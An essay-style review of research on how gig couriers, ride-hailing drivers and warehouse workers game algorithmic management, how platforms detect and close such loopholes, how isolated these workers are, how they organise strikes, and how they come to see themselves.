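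Cheon and Erickson applied the idea to Amazon warehouses. Over two years they followed three online groups of workers and interviewed 16 people, each from a different warehouse. The software calculates each worker's "rate", the number of items they handle per hour, and workers who fall below the required rate can lose their jobs. One worker said managers treated even 99.6% of the required rate as underperformance unless the worker had a good excuse.

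Workers had many ways to raise their scan rates. One printed the barcodes of shelves and items so she could scan them without walking to each location. Another, with ten copies of the same book to put away, scanned the book and the shelf ten times in a row and then shelved the whole pile. Others used the tracking system to get some rest. Pickers opened a menu screen before going to the bathroom, because time on that screen didn't count as time since their last scan.

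Cheon and Erickson call most of these tricks "active consenting-resistance", because the worker fools the tracking system but still tries to get a good rate. Sitting on a box for a quick break is "passive", because it breaks a rule and depends on nobody noticing. Workers count as refusing to play the game only if they try to avoid the system altogether, for example by clocking in with a fake location.

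The labels assume part of what they are supposed to show, because Cheon and Erickson adopt Burawoy's view that playing produces consent. On that view, a worker who uses a trick to meet the rate consents by definition. Their interviews show that people worked to keep their rates up, but not that they accepted the rates. The worker with the printed barcodes said she was worried about her rate, and many of the workers most wanted the company to treat them as people instead of numbers. They sound more like people complying under pressure than people who have forgotten who set the target.

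### What the managers learn

Gaming could also help a company more directly, by showing it where its software is weak. To study this from the companies' side, Dasgupta and colleagues held 37 interviews between July 2023 and April 2024 with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Some ran operations and others built pricing, data or machine-learning systems. Five had left their companies within the previous two years.

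So many orders pass through the system that the managers often discovered a trick by luck, perhaps a week or two after it began. They noticed payments they couldn't explain, or several customers complaining about the same courier. Sometimes they noticed only when couriers across a whole market had adopted the trick and it began to affect the company's performance figures, so a trick can end because couriers share it.

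Next, the managers looked for the cause, first checking their own system for faults and then testing other explanations. If they suspected that a courier was faking his location, they could check which mobile tower his phone was using or ask the restaurant whether he had picked up the food. They then classed what they found as gaming, fraud or a protest, which affected how they responded. Some fraud was tolerable, and one manager thought a healthy business would have less than 1%.

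Whether the company acted against fraud depended on its priorities at the time. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his colleagues knew about a lot of fraud but nobody cared, because the business was growing. Platforms later set up special teams to deal with it, but another manager described constant friction between the people fighting fraud and the heads of national markets, who had growth targets to meet.

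Measures against gaming could also affect customers and couriers who weren't gaming the system. One platform capped the fee for an order at £45 after couriers rejected orders so that the fee would rise. If couriers kept rejecting an order for more than 15 minutes, the platform told the customer that no rider was available. It also introduced a two-digit handover code to stop couriers from marking food as delivered when it wasn't. A manager said this cut such cases from about 2% to about 0.2%, though entering the code took up couriers' time. The platform also used facial recognition to prevent account sharing, and planned to make couriers scan a code at the restaurant to prove they were there.

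Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that workers who game the system end up testing and debugging it for free. The company closes the gaps these workers find, and the resulting fee cap and extra checks apply to honest couriers too. The researchers suggest that workers may have less and less room to maneuver as this continues.

Platforms responded differently to strikes, and some talked to unions or couriers' representatives. One manager said no automated system could fix a collective decision to stop work. But strikes had limited force too. A manager put the loss from one strike before Valentine's Day at about 13,000 and called it "peanuts", and a platform that is short of couriers can automatically remove restaurants from its app until it can cope. Even so, the researchers think strikes are more likely than individual tricks to win concessions.

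The interviews are good evidence of how companies find and close loopholes, but weaker evidence that workers' freedom to get around the rules shrinks over time, because the researchers didn't interview couriers or compare their earnings before and after a fix. The managers said that workers soon came up with new tricks. Platforms might also have introduced some of the controls anyway, since a handover code protects customers even when couriers aren't gaming the system. Workers' tricks do sometimes strengthen the system, but we don't know whether couriers as a group lose more from the fixes than they gain before them.

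### Which tricks are fair?

The managers had a moral objection to gaming as well as a financial one. They said that a courier who fakes his location spoils the atmosphere and takes opportunities from others. They have an obvious interest in seeing it this way, but that doesn't make them wrong. Who loses depends on the trick:

| Trick | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|
| Asking for five stars in advance | Later customers, who see an inflated score, and workers who don't ask |
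| Canceling on a passenger who seems irritable | The passenger, who has to wait for another driver |
| Logging off together to raise the fee | The platform, customers whose orders are late, and other couriers if a cap follows |
| Faking a location near a restaurant | Couriers who are really there |
| Marking undelivered food as delivered | The customer, and the platform that pays the refund |
| Scanning an item for a colleague who is in the bathroom | The employer, which loses a few minutes of recorded idle time |

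Most of the evidence about workers' own judgments is indirect, from remarks they made while describing their work. The freelancers and drivers whom Cameron and Rahman interviewed thought customers' ratings were arbitrary and the platforms wouldn't listen to complaints. This seems to have made it easier for them to justify influencing the ratings. A worker who believes the ratings are unfair can see a trick as a correction, even though getting customers to promise five stars makes the ratings even less accurate.

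Warehouse workers had a similar attitude. The man who scanned his books in one go was proud of it. He and a friend would also each scan an item at the other's station so that neither got into trouble for a short absence. This trick against the tracking system supported a norm of helping colleagues. One worker spoke less favorably of people trying to "cheat the system", such as friends whom Amazon fired for sitting in the break room while clocked in.

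Other tricks shift the burden to a colleague. In one warehouse, pickers whose route was too spread out would log out of the scanner and wait five minutes. The software then gave the route to someone else, and the pickers would probably get a better one when they logged back in. The worker who described this called it one of the most common tricks and didn't condemn it. It may be easier to accept than handing a colleague the bad route in person, because the software picks who gets it and the two workers may never meet.

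In Burawoy's factory, workers enforced a norm, the 140% ceiling, that limited how far the game could go. App workers have just as much reason for restraint, because a trick that too many people use is likely to attract managers' attention. But a worker who holds back gives up the benefit, while others can keep using the trick until the company stops it.

Refusing orders together also depends on a norm. Suppose ten couriers are waiting outside a restaurant where orders pay £4, and the fee rises to £6 if all ten decline. Over ten orders, each courier can expect to make one delivery, and would earn £6 for it instead of £4. But the courier who is offered the £4 order must give up a certain £4 for a one-in-ten chance of £6, which is worth 60p on average. Declining makes sense for him only if he trusts the others to do the same when their turn comes. A manager would call this gaming the system,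 but the couriers may well regard anyone who accepts the £4 as a cheat.

### Their own aims, or the measure's?

Gaming the algorithm can suggest that workers keep their own aims. Workers who fool a scanner to get a longer break clearly want something besides a good rate. Even raising the rate can give workers some freedom. One warehouse worker built up a high rate by picking large quantities of chocolate bars first, then used the surplus to take more time over heavy items such as popcorn machines.

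Gaming the algorithm can also look like becoming more absorbed in it, since someone who spends the day working on a number may come to care about it more. When Cameron and Rahman asked drivers how they knew whether they were doing a good job, most gave their rating to two decimal places, and most checked it after every ride. Yet drivers in the same study called ratings arbitrary. Workers may distrust a score and still judge themselves by it, so their complaints don't show whether they are free of its influence.

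Researchers could separate the two readings by watching experienced drivers on a platform with a published cut-off, where a single bad rating can hardly hurt them. If drivers screen passengers only to protect their accounts, they should do it less as their margin above the cut-off grows. If they keep canceling rides and losing fares to protect the second decimal of their rating, that would suggest they have come to care about the number itself. Researchers would also have to rule out other reasons for canceling, such as not wanting to spend half an hour with a rude passenger or not trusting the published cut-off.

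Testing Burawoy's claim would require following workers from before they learn the tricks. If playing the game produces consent, workers who become good at it should grow less interested in changing the rate or joining a strike than similar colleagues who don't play. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action among the warehouse workers they studied, which fits the claim. But they point out that Amazon monitors and thwarts attempts to organize, which could explain the lack of action just as well. Couriers offer some evidence against the claim, since they reject orders together both to raise a fee for the evening and to strike over pay.

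## Does app work isolate people, and how do they still organise?

Couriers can refuse low-paying orders together only if they trust one another, and app work gives them few chances to build that trust. Surveys in Canada and the UK find that platform workers are lonelier than other workers, although it is hard to tell how much of the loneliness the work causes. Yet couriers in several countries have gone on strike, and in the best-studied cases many had got to know one another while waiting for orders.

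### Lonelier than other workers

*Über-Alienated* (Glavin, Bierman and Schieman, 2021) found that platform workers reported more isolation and powerlessness than other workers. It analyzed two national surveys of Canadian workers, one of 2,460 people in September 2019 and one of 2,469 in March 2020. The surveys asked how often in the past month people had lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. They measured powerlessness with questions such as whether people agreed that they had little control over what happened to them.

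In an earlier draft of the paper, Glavin and colleagues gave the size of these gaps in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary:

| How much higher platform workers scored | September 2019 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, before adjustment | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Loneliness, after adjustment | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Powerlessness, before adjustment | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Powerlessness, after adjustment | 0.22 | 0.20 |

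The adjustment accounts for differences in income, age, family, occupation, working hours and financial strain, such as trouble paying bills. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a gap of half a standard deviation means the average platform worker is lonelier than about 69% of other workers, or about 60% after the adjustment. Money explains some but not most of the difference. Adding financial strain to the other controls reduced the gap by about 20% for loneliness and 35% for powerlessness.

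The published paper also found that driving for a ride-hailing app was more strongly linked to both feelings than online work was. This is surprising, because drivers meet people all day, while online workers may meet nobody. In their draft, the researchers had described online work as particularly prone to isolation, but they also noted that drivers' conversations with passengers are brief and that drivers have to perform for a good review. One Uber driver they quoted called it "'lone wolf' kind of work". Drivers who work evenings are also away from their families, whereas freelancers working at home may have family nearby.

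As with the survey of workers' fears, each person answered only once, so the cause is uncertain. Moving to a new country or losing a job could both make someone lonely and push them into app work. Finding the same gap twice makes it unlikely to be due to chance, but doesn't rule out this kind of explanation. The surveys also counted anyone who did paid work through an app, so they grouped people who drive only on Saturdays with people who drive all week.

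*National survey of mental health and life satisfaction of gig workers* (2022) compared British gig workers with both employees and the unemployed. It covered 17,722 adults during the pandemic, 429 of them gig workers. Gig workers' mental health was worse than employees' but better than that of the unemployed. Loneliness and money worries together accounted for the gap with employees. Gig workers did better than the unemployed because they had fewer money worries, and loneliness did not explain any of that difference.

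Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gig work and mental health during the Covid-19 pandemic*, followed people who had no paid work at first. Men who moved into gig work ended up with better mental health than men who stayed out of work, partly because they were less lonely. Their mental health was worse than that of men who found regular jobs, partly because they were lonelier. Women who moved into gig work did no better than women who stayed out of work. They did worse than women who found regular jobs, but loneliness did not explain the difference.

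Whether app work isolates a man may depend on what he would otherwise be doing. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but those who found regular jobs may have had more friends or better health to begin with.

The amount of app work probably matters too. *Gendered dynamics of gig economy dependence and life satisfaction* (2026) used four rounds of a British survey between 2019 and 2024 and found that heavy dependence on gig work lowered life satisfaction, while light dependence made no significant difference. This result is about life satisfaction rather than loneliness, but it suggests that surveys that group occasional drivers with full-time ones may understate the effect on full-time drivers.

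### What removes contact

People in an office or factory get to know their colleagues without trying, because they share a canteen and a supervisor. Delivery apps usually give couriers no way to message each other. *Workers’ Health under Algorithmic Management*, a research review, describes interviews with food couriers in India who were not based at a particular restaurant and spent most of their time making deliveries. They had few chances to see even their friends and family, and felt lonely.

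Yao, Weden and colleagues interviewed 20 American drivers, delivery workers and handymen in July 2020 for *Together But Alone* (2021). Fifteen knew other gig workers personally, but for 12 of them these were friends or relatives they had not met through the work.

App workers can be isolated even when they work in the same place, because they compete for the same work. One shopper for Instacart, a grocery delivery company, kept running into other shoppers at the supermarket and blamed the company's hiring for the shortage of good orders. Another delivery worker saw no reason to befriend people waiting on the same corner, since they would reduce her earnings. Platforms don't pay workers for waiting, so they can add more of them cheaply, and established workers have reason to see each newcomer as a rival.

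Dragana Mrvos, a researcher who drove 103 trips for Uber in Tampa, Florida, interviewed 20 drivers for *Illusioned and Alienated*. They had weak ties and were suspicious of one another, even though Uber drivers in Tampa wait together for passengers at the airport. Dissatisfaction led some to organise, but their isolation kept this from growing into a lasting movement.

App workers also lack a supervisor to talk to. Middle managers in large companies used to make sure that workers had equipment, a clear schedule and enough information, and gave them feedback and support. Vertesi and Enriquez (2025) argue in *The Ghost of Middle Management* that platforms removed these managers and automated only part of their work, leaving workers to do the rest without pay. They call this "automation by omission". Many of the questions workers ask one another online are ones they would once have asked a manager.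 An Instacart shopper who couldn't deliver an order told Yao and colleagues that the company's support line was no help 99% of the time.

When workers have only an app to explain decisions, they can come to believe that the company is ignoring or mistrusting them. *Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management* acknowledges, however, that some people are better off without a manager.

### What online groups provide

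Many workers look for colleagues on Facebook and Reddit. Yao and colleagues analyzed more than 1,600 posts from groups for American drivers and found that about 80% asked for or gave information. In one New York group, about a fifth of the posts they collected in spring 2020 were about the government's new unemployment payments, as members tried to work out how to claim them.

Workers found it helpful to learn about each other's problems. One driver read about another who had lost his account after a passenger complained, and planned what he would do in the same position. When a delivery worker's app crashed, he found three or four people online with the same problem and was relieved that he wasn't the only one.

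The groups offered much less comfort. A fifth of the posts were rants, but fewer than 4% expressed compassion or offered prayers. These workers often ignored complaints or found them annoying, whereas complaints in online groups for people with an illness tend to attract sympathy. None of the 20 interviewees had made a friend through the groups. When they felt low during the pandemic, all of them turned to family and friends.

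Competition limited even how much information workers shared. Thirteen interviewees mostly read without posting, and four said they kept information to themselves because of competition. One knew a restaurant that supplied one $30 order after another, each only a few minutes' drive away. He would have told a friend who asked, but not the group, because more couriers there would mean fewer orders for him.

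Another believed people were more honest in national groups than in local ones because workers in different states don't compete for the same orders. If he is right, workers share more freely with people they are less likely to meet or strike with.

Yao and colleagues studied whether the groups helped with strikes by reading 17 Reddit discussions of two strikes, one by ride-hailing drivers in May 2019 and one by Instacart shoppers in March 2020. None of the posts discussed how to organize the strike. Of the 170 comments they analyzed, 16 came from people who were joining and 41 from people who were not. Another 30 came from people who supported the strike but didn't say whether they would take part, and 71 from people who opposed it.

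But these were the most popular comments in large public forums, which the companies could also read, so people planning a strike have good reason to do it elsewhere. Some interviewees were more active in small private chats with people they already knew or with drivers from the same country, and the study did not analyze those chats. The study shows that big forums are poor places to organize, but workers may have better ones.

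### From a waiting point to a strike

Having no supervisor nearby isolates workers, but it also lets them talk freely. Tassinari and Maccarrone (2020), in *Riders on the Storm*, traced how this led to strikes at the food delivery companies Deliveroo, in London and Brighton, and Foodora, in Turin. They interviewed couriers and union organizers, attended four riders' meetings and read more than 500 news articles, press releases and Facebook posts. They openly sympathized with the riders and sought out people who had taken part, so their account explains how strikers came together better than it explains why others stayed away.

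Riders began organising while they waited for orders in squares, in parks and outside busy restaurants, where they saw the same people day after day. When a platform takes on too many couriers, they earn less and have more time to discuss it. A rider in Brighton said the protests there started because people spent more time together when orders became scarce.

The couriers also had group chats for allocating shifts and sorting out practical problems. When they began to complain there, they found that others had the same complaints. Later they set up their own WhatsApp groups, where they helped one another with punctures, accidents, faults in the app and swapping shifts. Tassinari and Maccarrone see this everyday help as "embryonic solidarity", a sense of shared interests that may or may not lead to collective action. Helping one another gives people a reason to trust each other before they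 have to take any risks.

Riders at Deliveroo and Foodora disliked the lack of sick pay, the unexplained changes to the app and the secrecy over who got which orders. A pay change that affected many of them at once finally set off the strikes. In August 2016 Deliveroo announced that it would pay its London riders per delivery instead of per hour. About 150 moped riders gathered outside its offices, and many cyclists soon joined them. Hundreds of riders logged out of the app on and off for six days. Foodora announced the same kind of change in Turin, and riders there logged out together in October.

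The riders in London won more than those in Turin. In London, Deliveroo agreed not to impose the new pay system and offered a voluntary trial with a month of guaranteed wages. In Turin, Foodora raised its fee per delivery and arranged discounts on bike repairs, but refused to bring back hourly pay or to treat riders as employees. It also declined to renew the contracts of some of the most active protesters.

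Interviewees estimated that 15% to 25% of Foodora's roughly 300 couriers in Turin took part in the protests, or about 45 to 75 people. Almost three-quarters of the couriers had earlier backed a letter of requests to the company, so many evidently shared the grievances but wouldn't risk their income over them. Some of the newer and occasional riders found safer ways to help, such as slipping leaflets into customers' food bags.

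Striking also changed the riders who took part. Riders told Tassinari and Maccarrone that standing together outside the offices made them feel powerful, and that they had discovered how easy it was to act. One described a group in Turin who still thought of themselves as riders after Foodora had got rid of them. Solidarity was therefore a cause of the strikes and partly a result of them, so researchers who interview strikers afterwards may overestimate how much solidarity they had at the start.

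Riders said the companies also learned from the strikes. In Brighton, riders said Deliveroo began giving more orders to moped riders, who then had less reason to complain about low pay. Riders also reported bonuses timed to coincide with planned protests. Because riders can't see how the app allocates orders, they couldn't prove that it was rewarding some of them or punishing others.

Couriers have kept organizing, with and without established unions. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, a small union already active among London's couriers, supported the Deliveroo riders after their first protest. In Bologna, a group that riders set up themselves represented them for years, until the local branch of CGIL, Italy's largest union, took over. Plough's *Building Solidarity in Europe's Gig Economy* (2025) reports on more recent efforts by riders in London, Berlin and Copenhagen.

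Bessa and colleagues (2022), cited by Martindale and colleagues, analysed news coverage from around the world. Their analysis suggests that some platform workers will protest over their employment status as well as pay. News coverage is the obvious way to track protests by people who mostly have no union, but it will miss small ones, such as a dozen couriers switching off their phones for an evening.

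### Where solidarity forms and where it doesn't

Most reported courier strikes in China have been by couriers who choose their own hours and deal with the platform only through an app. Other couriers do similar deliveries, mostly full-time, for outside contractors that assign them to a shared station with a supervisor. These station couriers account for fewer of the reported strikes, which suggests that meeting colleagues is not enough to produce strikes.

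In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), a study of Chinese couriers' protests, the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei argues that solidarity depends on "platform architecture". *Dynamics of Platform Architecture and Labor Unrest* (Chan, 2025) describes this as the technological, legal and organizational ways a platform controls work, and applies the idea to strikes by Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong in 2021 and 2022.

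A station supervisor can settle a complaint before it spreads, or notice who is stirring up trouble, better than an app can. This may be why the couriers with less contact strike more. The difference could also come partly from news coverage, because the reported strikes were mostly large and prominent, and a stoppage at one station might never make the news. A scholar quoted in Stanford Social Innovation Review thinks the main contribution of Lei's work is to show that gig workers can build solidarity even if they never meet in person.

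Remote freelancers have no waiting points, yet half of the remote platform workers in a European survey cited by Martindale and colleagues agreed that they would join a union or association for freelancers if there were one. In a survey of 262 Deliveroo couriers in Belgium, 27% said they would probably or definitely join a union if they had a problem at work. The questions differ too much to show that freelancers are keener, and saying yes in a survey doesn't commit anyone to joining.

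Some remote workers have also acted together. Yao and colleagues describe Dynamo, an online community that researchers designed for people who do small tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It helped them organize, and the researchers considered it a huge success. So workers can build solidarity without waiting points, although waiting points make it easier.

Workers deciding whether to strike also need to know how many others will join. About 300 couriers who keep meeting in the same squares can make a reasonable guess. An Instacart shopper could only watch how fast orders disappeared from the app, and one who tried this lost a $78 order to someone quicker. A driver told Yao and colleagues that a strike would make no difference unless at least half the workers joined. The Deliveroo riders won concessions with far fewer, but a worker who believes half must join and can't see the others will probably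 keep working.

Strikers have less power where a company can easily replace them. Migrant couriers in large Chinese cities may not be able to bargain by refusing to work, because platforms can hire other newcomers or tempt them with short-term benefits, according to platform.coop's *Uyghur Food Couriers*. Riders in China's outlying industrial areas seem to do better. In *Cultures of Solidarity among Platform Workers at China’s Industrial Periphery*, Zhou found that they win concessions from managers and local government through "collective action without collective forms", which Zhou attributes to a culture of solidarity.

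Part-timers have less reason to take part in collective action. In Turin and the UK, regular riders were more involved than occasional ones because they knew one another better and needed the money more. One American who delivered food as a side job doubted he would take a strike there seriously, but said he might if it were at his main job. Needing the money can also keep people from taking part, since couriers who live on it have the most to lose. Some Instacart shoppers stayed at work because they had bills to pay. Other workers see no sense in striking because they regard themselves as businesses, a view the next section examines.

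Workers who share grievances may still not unite if their work differs. Lundh, Kvart and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Health in Platform Work by Comparing Freelancers, Couriers, and Taxi Drivers*, worked with 16 platform workers in Stockholm. Freelancers, couriers and taxi drivers all said they had little chance to negotiate prices or challenge the platforms' decisions. The researchers planned a joint meeting to agree on recommendations, but it never took place because the groups differed in language, working conditions and priorities.

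Workers' backgrounds can also affect who organises within a single company. Latin American moped riders led the first Deliveroo protests in London, and Brazilian riders' networks got many people to join. Those who later joined the union were mainly younger cyclists from Britain and elsewhere in the EU. In Turin, where nearly all the first strikers were Italian, the riders' group later struggled to involve migrants, who seemed to feel they had more to lose.

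These cases suggest that no single condition is necessary. Couriers have organized without a union, and remote workers have organized without a meeting place. In the cases with the clearest results, workers already knew one another, could talk out of the company's sight, and faced a sudden change that hurt many of them together. But researchers tend to study places where a strike happened, so there may be many cities where couriers had all three conditions and took no action, and nobody wrote about them.

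### What workers come to expect of one another

Helping someone fix a puncture becomes a norm, rather than just a kindness, when riders expect it of one another and think less of someone who cycles past. Tassinari and Maccarrone describe feelings of responsibility among the riders, which suggests such a norm, but they give little evidence of how riders treated people who didn't help.

Norms are easier to see when people argue about them. During the 2019 ride-hailing strike, one driver on Reddit mocked the idea that he was crossing a picket line by logging in at home. "There are no scabs because we choose to work," he wrote. He was evidently answering people who thought drivers should stay offline, and he appealed to a different norm, that each independent contractor decides for himself whether to work. Other commenters agreed. One Instacart shopper, who had made $1,000 the week before, offered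 to take any orders the strikers didn't want.

It is harder to show that workers have a norm against accepting low-paid orders, because they would also have to object when others accepted them. Some couriers refuse these orders together to raise the fee, as the managers in the previous section described. But many who turn down a bad order are only looking after themselves. Several supporters of the American strikes explained their decision by saying that the pay was no longer worth their time.

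Yao and colleagues heard one such objection, about who was working rather than which orders they took. A ride-hailing driver had met a lawyer who was driving his BMW for Uber or a similar app during the pandemic because he was bored. The driver thought the lawyer was hurting people who needed the money and should reconsider. The lawyer had broken no platform rule, since anyone who qualifies can drive.

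Workers also disagree about what they owe newcomers. In many online communities, experienced members answer beginners' questions because others once answered theirs. Some gig workers felt no duty to do this. One had spent months working out his methods and thought others should "pay for their lessons too".

Most food delivery riders stay for months rather than years, according to Plough, which is a problem for any norm that new workers have to learn. In Turin and the UK, the people who had built up trust during the first strikes gradually left. The riders' groups responded by holding social events and bike repair sessions, partly so that new riders could meet experienced ones.

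## How do workers come to see themselves?

Some drivers worked through a strike because they saw themselves as independent contractors. Many platform workers say they are their own boss, although software sets their pay and a low rating can end their work. The same people often complain about unpredictable income and tight control. Researchers disagree about whether workers' sense of freedom reflects real freedom in the job or results from how platforms manage them.

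### A hundred small choices

Lindsey Cameron, who teaches management at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told the school's online magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that many of the ride-hailing drivers she interviewed really liked the work. She had expected them to be miserable, and she disliked the work herself when she drove for Uber part-time for three years.

Cameron (2024), in *The Making of the Good Bad Job*, uses seven years of research on ride-hailing to explain why. The software divides the work into small steps, and drivers make choices at many of them, such as whether to accept a ride, whose GPS directions to follow, whether to chat with the passenger and what rating to give. A driver may complete only a dozen rides in a shift but interact with the algorithm more than a hundred times, Cameron says in the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*. In Knowledge at Wharton's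 *How Algorithmic Management Is Changing Gig Work*, she calls these choices "small but real". A driver can turn down a fare, for example, but can't negotiate it.

Drivers use these choices in opposite ways. Some mostly follow the app's suggestions, which Cameron calls "engagement tactics". Others use "deviance tactics", such as declining several rides in a row to push up the fare. She argues that both produce consent. Much as Burawoy did, she uses the word to mean active and enthusiastic cooperation with what managers want. Both kinds of driver come to see themselves as skillful and stay online, which is what the company needs.

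One man Cameron interviewed, who drove mainly in a college town, waited outside the dormitories on the day before Thanksgiving and kept pressing "decline" until he got $160 for an airport trip that usually paid $40. Cameron counts this as consent because the driver stayed on the app and eventually took a passenger to the airport.

If Cameron's theory counts both obeying the app and outwitting it as consent, it is hard to see what drivers could do, short of leaving, that would be evidence against it. A platform could test the theory by automatically assigning rides to some drivers at the same rates. The theory predicts that these drivers would become less enthusiastic, but that might be more because they missed the money they made by refusing bad rides than because they missed the feeling of choosing.

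Cameron calls the result a "good bad job", a job whose appeal and meaning hide its structural problems. Drivers told her they earned more than they had at Walmart or a gas station. The job is also open to people other employers turn away, such as immigrants whose qualifications aren't recognized in the United States, or people who have been in prison or ill for a long time. But drivers may earn less than the minimum wage, and their insurance covers less while they wait for a ride than while they carry a passenger.

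They also have little recourse when the software makes a mistake. One driver lost access to the app for three days, supposedly because of something he had said to a woman, and couldn't pay a utility bill. The company then apologized and said the system had confused him with another driver.

### Friendly drivers and fast drivers

Drivers who like the work like it for different reasons. For *"Making Out" While Driving*, Cameron (2022) interviewed 63 drivers in 23 North American cities, most of them more than once, and found that they turned the work into one of two games.

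In the relational game, drivers try to give passengers a good experience. One kept three phone chargers, an umbrella and two blankets in his car. When two hungry football fans got stuck in traffic with him, he gave them water and sausage, and joked that they would talk about him for the rest of their lives. Another driver called her talks with upset passengers "7-minute interventions". These drivers didn't report earning more in tips than others. They judged their success by the ratings and compliments shown in the app, and tended to trust its advice on when and where to drive.

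In the efficiency game, drivers try to make the most money in the least time. One refused to stop at McDonald's because he would earn 17 cents a minute in the line and his car would smell of fries. These drivers most wanted to know how much they earned after fuel, waiting time and wear on the car. The app didn't show them this, so they kept their own ledgers and spreadsheets. Many suspected the software of giving them bad rides on purpose.

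Cameron links the games to two ways drivers saw themselves, a "winner self" and a "loser self". Friendly drivers could see in the app that they were doing well, whereas fast drivers could never be sure they had got the best rides. If she is right, what an app displays can affect whether people feel competent. But drivers who were already content may simply have been friendlier to passengers.

Cameron identifies her interviewees by number, which shows that several of them were among both the winners and the losers. The driver who covered her car in unicorn decals and praised the freedom of the job also mocked the app's badges and said she would rather have cash. An immigrant from Central Asia said driving had been very good for his English, but he also said he could see nothing good in the future in this type of job. He later became a city bus driver. Cameron interviewed people up to three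 times over several years, so they may have changed their minds between interviews, though they may also have held both views at once. She found that most drivers mainly played one game, but a driver's self-image seems less settled than the labels suggest.

### Control by way of identity

*Selling the self* (Cameron, Conzon and Lam, 2025) offers an explanation that also covers freelancers and social media creators. It uses the term "platform paradox" for the gap between the image of the independent entrepreneur and the reality of the work. It attributes this gap to "neo-normative control", in which a company encourages people to express their individuality in ways that serve its goals. For example, a Lyft advertisement told drivers, "Maybe the best boss you've ever had is you."

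One form of algorithmic control makes the worker into a product. A client on TaskRabbit picks a particular person to assemble a bookcase, so workers have to present themselves as a brand and keep adjusting it to appeal to clients and rank well in search results.

Platforms also invite people to bring their "whole self" to work. Drivers play their own music and decorate their cars, and parents deliver meals with their children in the back seat. This can be pleasant, but it also extends work into the rest of life. A mother in one of the studies that Cameron and colleagues review checked her phone for work at the park and worked in the car during her daughter's dance class.

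The third form is game-like rewards, such as badges, status tiers and bonuses that Uber calls "Quests". Sarah Mason, a researcher who drove for Lyft, sometimes worked more than 50 hours a week to earn a bonus for completing a set number of rides. To get it, she accepted nearly every request, including some that felt dangerous.

Cameron and colleagues argue that these controls lead workers to overestimate the skills and free time they are gaining. Much of what workers learn is useful only on one app. Some airport drivers, for example, have learned to wait four minutes before telling a passenger she is in the wrong place, so they can collect a cancellation fee before she reaches the car. Workers are formally free to choose their hours, but they get work only when there is customer demand, and freelancers worry that slow replies will lower their ranking.

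*Selling the self* is a theoretical review that illustrates its argument with other researchers' interviews. It doesn't test whether advertisements or badges change how people see themselves. Cameron and colleagues acknowledge that systematic comparisons of working time on platforms and in other jobs are lacking.

Some of Cameron's interviews don't fit the theory well. The Central Asian driver's English was useful well beyond the app. A woman with several auto-immune diseases, who had gone more than 15 years without a steady job, said driving was building her "back up to a person". In her first year she got a credit card, a car and an apartment. The review quotes her remark as an example of how people respond to the ideal of entrepreneurship, but she had good reason to be proud regardless of what the advertisements promised.

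Workers whose jobs fit around their families don't necessarily side with the company. The Marxist Sociology Blog's *Gender, Class, and the Gig Economy* (2020) describes a study of American food delivery workers in which 74% of survey respondents and 39 of 50 interviewees were women. The researchers found much evidence of what Temma Kaplan called "female consciousness", roughly the acceptance of women's traditional duty to care for a household. They argue that it is fully compatible with hostility toward company bosses and well-off customers.

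### Stories that nobody contradicts

Colleagues and managers help shape how people see themselves at work, for instance by asking for their advice or passing them over for promotion. Platform workers mostly lack this feedback. Alacovska and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal identity work*, add that opaque matching makes it harder to form a stable work identity, because workers can't see the systems that affect whether they succeed.

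Anicich (2022), in *Flexing and floundering in the on-demand economy*, studied how people cope by delivering food for 130 hours, conducting 40 interviews, and observing company meetings and online forums. Drivers found it depersonalizing to work alone under an app's instructions. But nobody was there to dispute their account of themselves, so they could interpret what happened in a flattering way, which Anicich calls "narrative flexing". They did this privately, by arranging events into a story, fantasizing or rationalizing, and also by telling stories to other drivers online.

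*Driving to Make Dollars and Sense* describes how drivers connected brief encounters with customers to who they had been and who they hoped to become. For example, a courier who used to be a cook and wants to open a café might treat every pickup as a chance to study the competition. On a night with poor tips, he could still tell himself that he had learned something.

This may be how some people feel independent while an app directs them. It is also a reason to be cautious about interviews, because workers have often had months to polish the story they tell, and researchers rarely know enough to contradict it.

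Workers don't always accept flattering descriptions of themselves. During the pandemic, people began to call grocery delivery workers heroes. According to *Heroes From Above But Not (Always) From Within?*, some Instacart shoppers adopted the label easily, while others struggled with it.

### A profile and a percentage

Freelancers on Upwork have less freedom to describe themselves in their own way, because the platform shows clients a standardized version of them. *Platform-mediated Markets, Online Freelance Workers and Deconstructed Identities* draws on two rounds of interviews with 50 freelancers, in early 2020 and the following winter. A profile includes a photo, an hourly rate and skills from a standard list. Upwork calculates how complete it is, and freelancers with incomplete profiles can't get certain badges. The researchers say this produces a "deconstructed identity", in which a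 person becomes a bundle of skills and scores.

The freelancers worked hard on this version of themselves. One used a 12-year-old photo because it was high quality. He also checked his score every day, although Upwork updated it only every two weeks. Another heard that business owners had become obsessed with search engine optimization, so he added to his profile that he did that too.

A freelancer can add a fashionable skill to advertise himself without believing that it reveals much about him. But the same man also identified with his rating. He said he had become obsessed with it and used it as a standard "to know that I am doing well". Most of the study's examples are closer to advertising. They are convincing evidence that Upwork controls how clients see freelancers, but much weaker evidence that freelancers come to see themselves in the same way.

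Some freelancers rejected the platform's picture of them. A woman who built websites treated her own site as her "main hub" and set up profiles elsewhere to fill the first page of search results for her name. Others hid contact details in attached files so clients could reach them outside Upwork. They had good reason not to rely on one profile, because Upwork removed nearly 700,000 profiles overnight in March 2020, including some of the research team's.

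A worker can reject the template and still accept the score. One man rewrote his introduction as a story about his life because it "feels more like me", but he was also pleased with his Top Rated badge and called himself "a premier person".

Drivers can also reject the image of themselves as entrepreneurs. One of Cameron's interviewees analyzed which areas were busy and planned his hours around them, as a small business owner might, but he told her he wasn't proud of it. He thought the gig economy took advantage of people who didn't know any better, and he didn't want to be grouped with them.

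### Entrepreneur, score or passing through

Workers in these studies describe themselves in three ways. Some see themselves as entrepreneurs, some judge themselves by a score, and others regard the job as temporary. The same person can do more than one of these.

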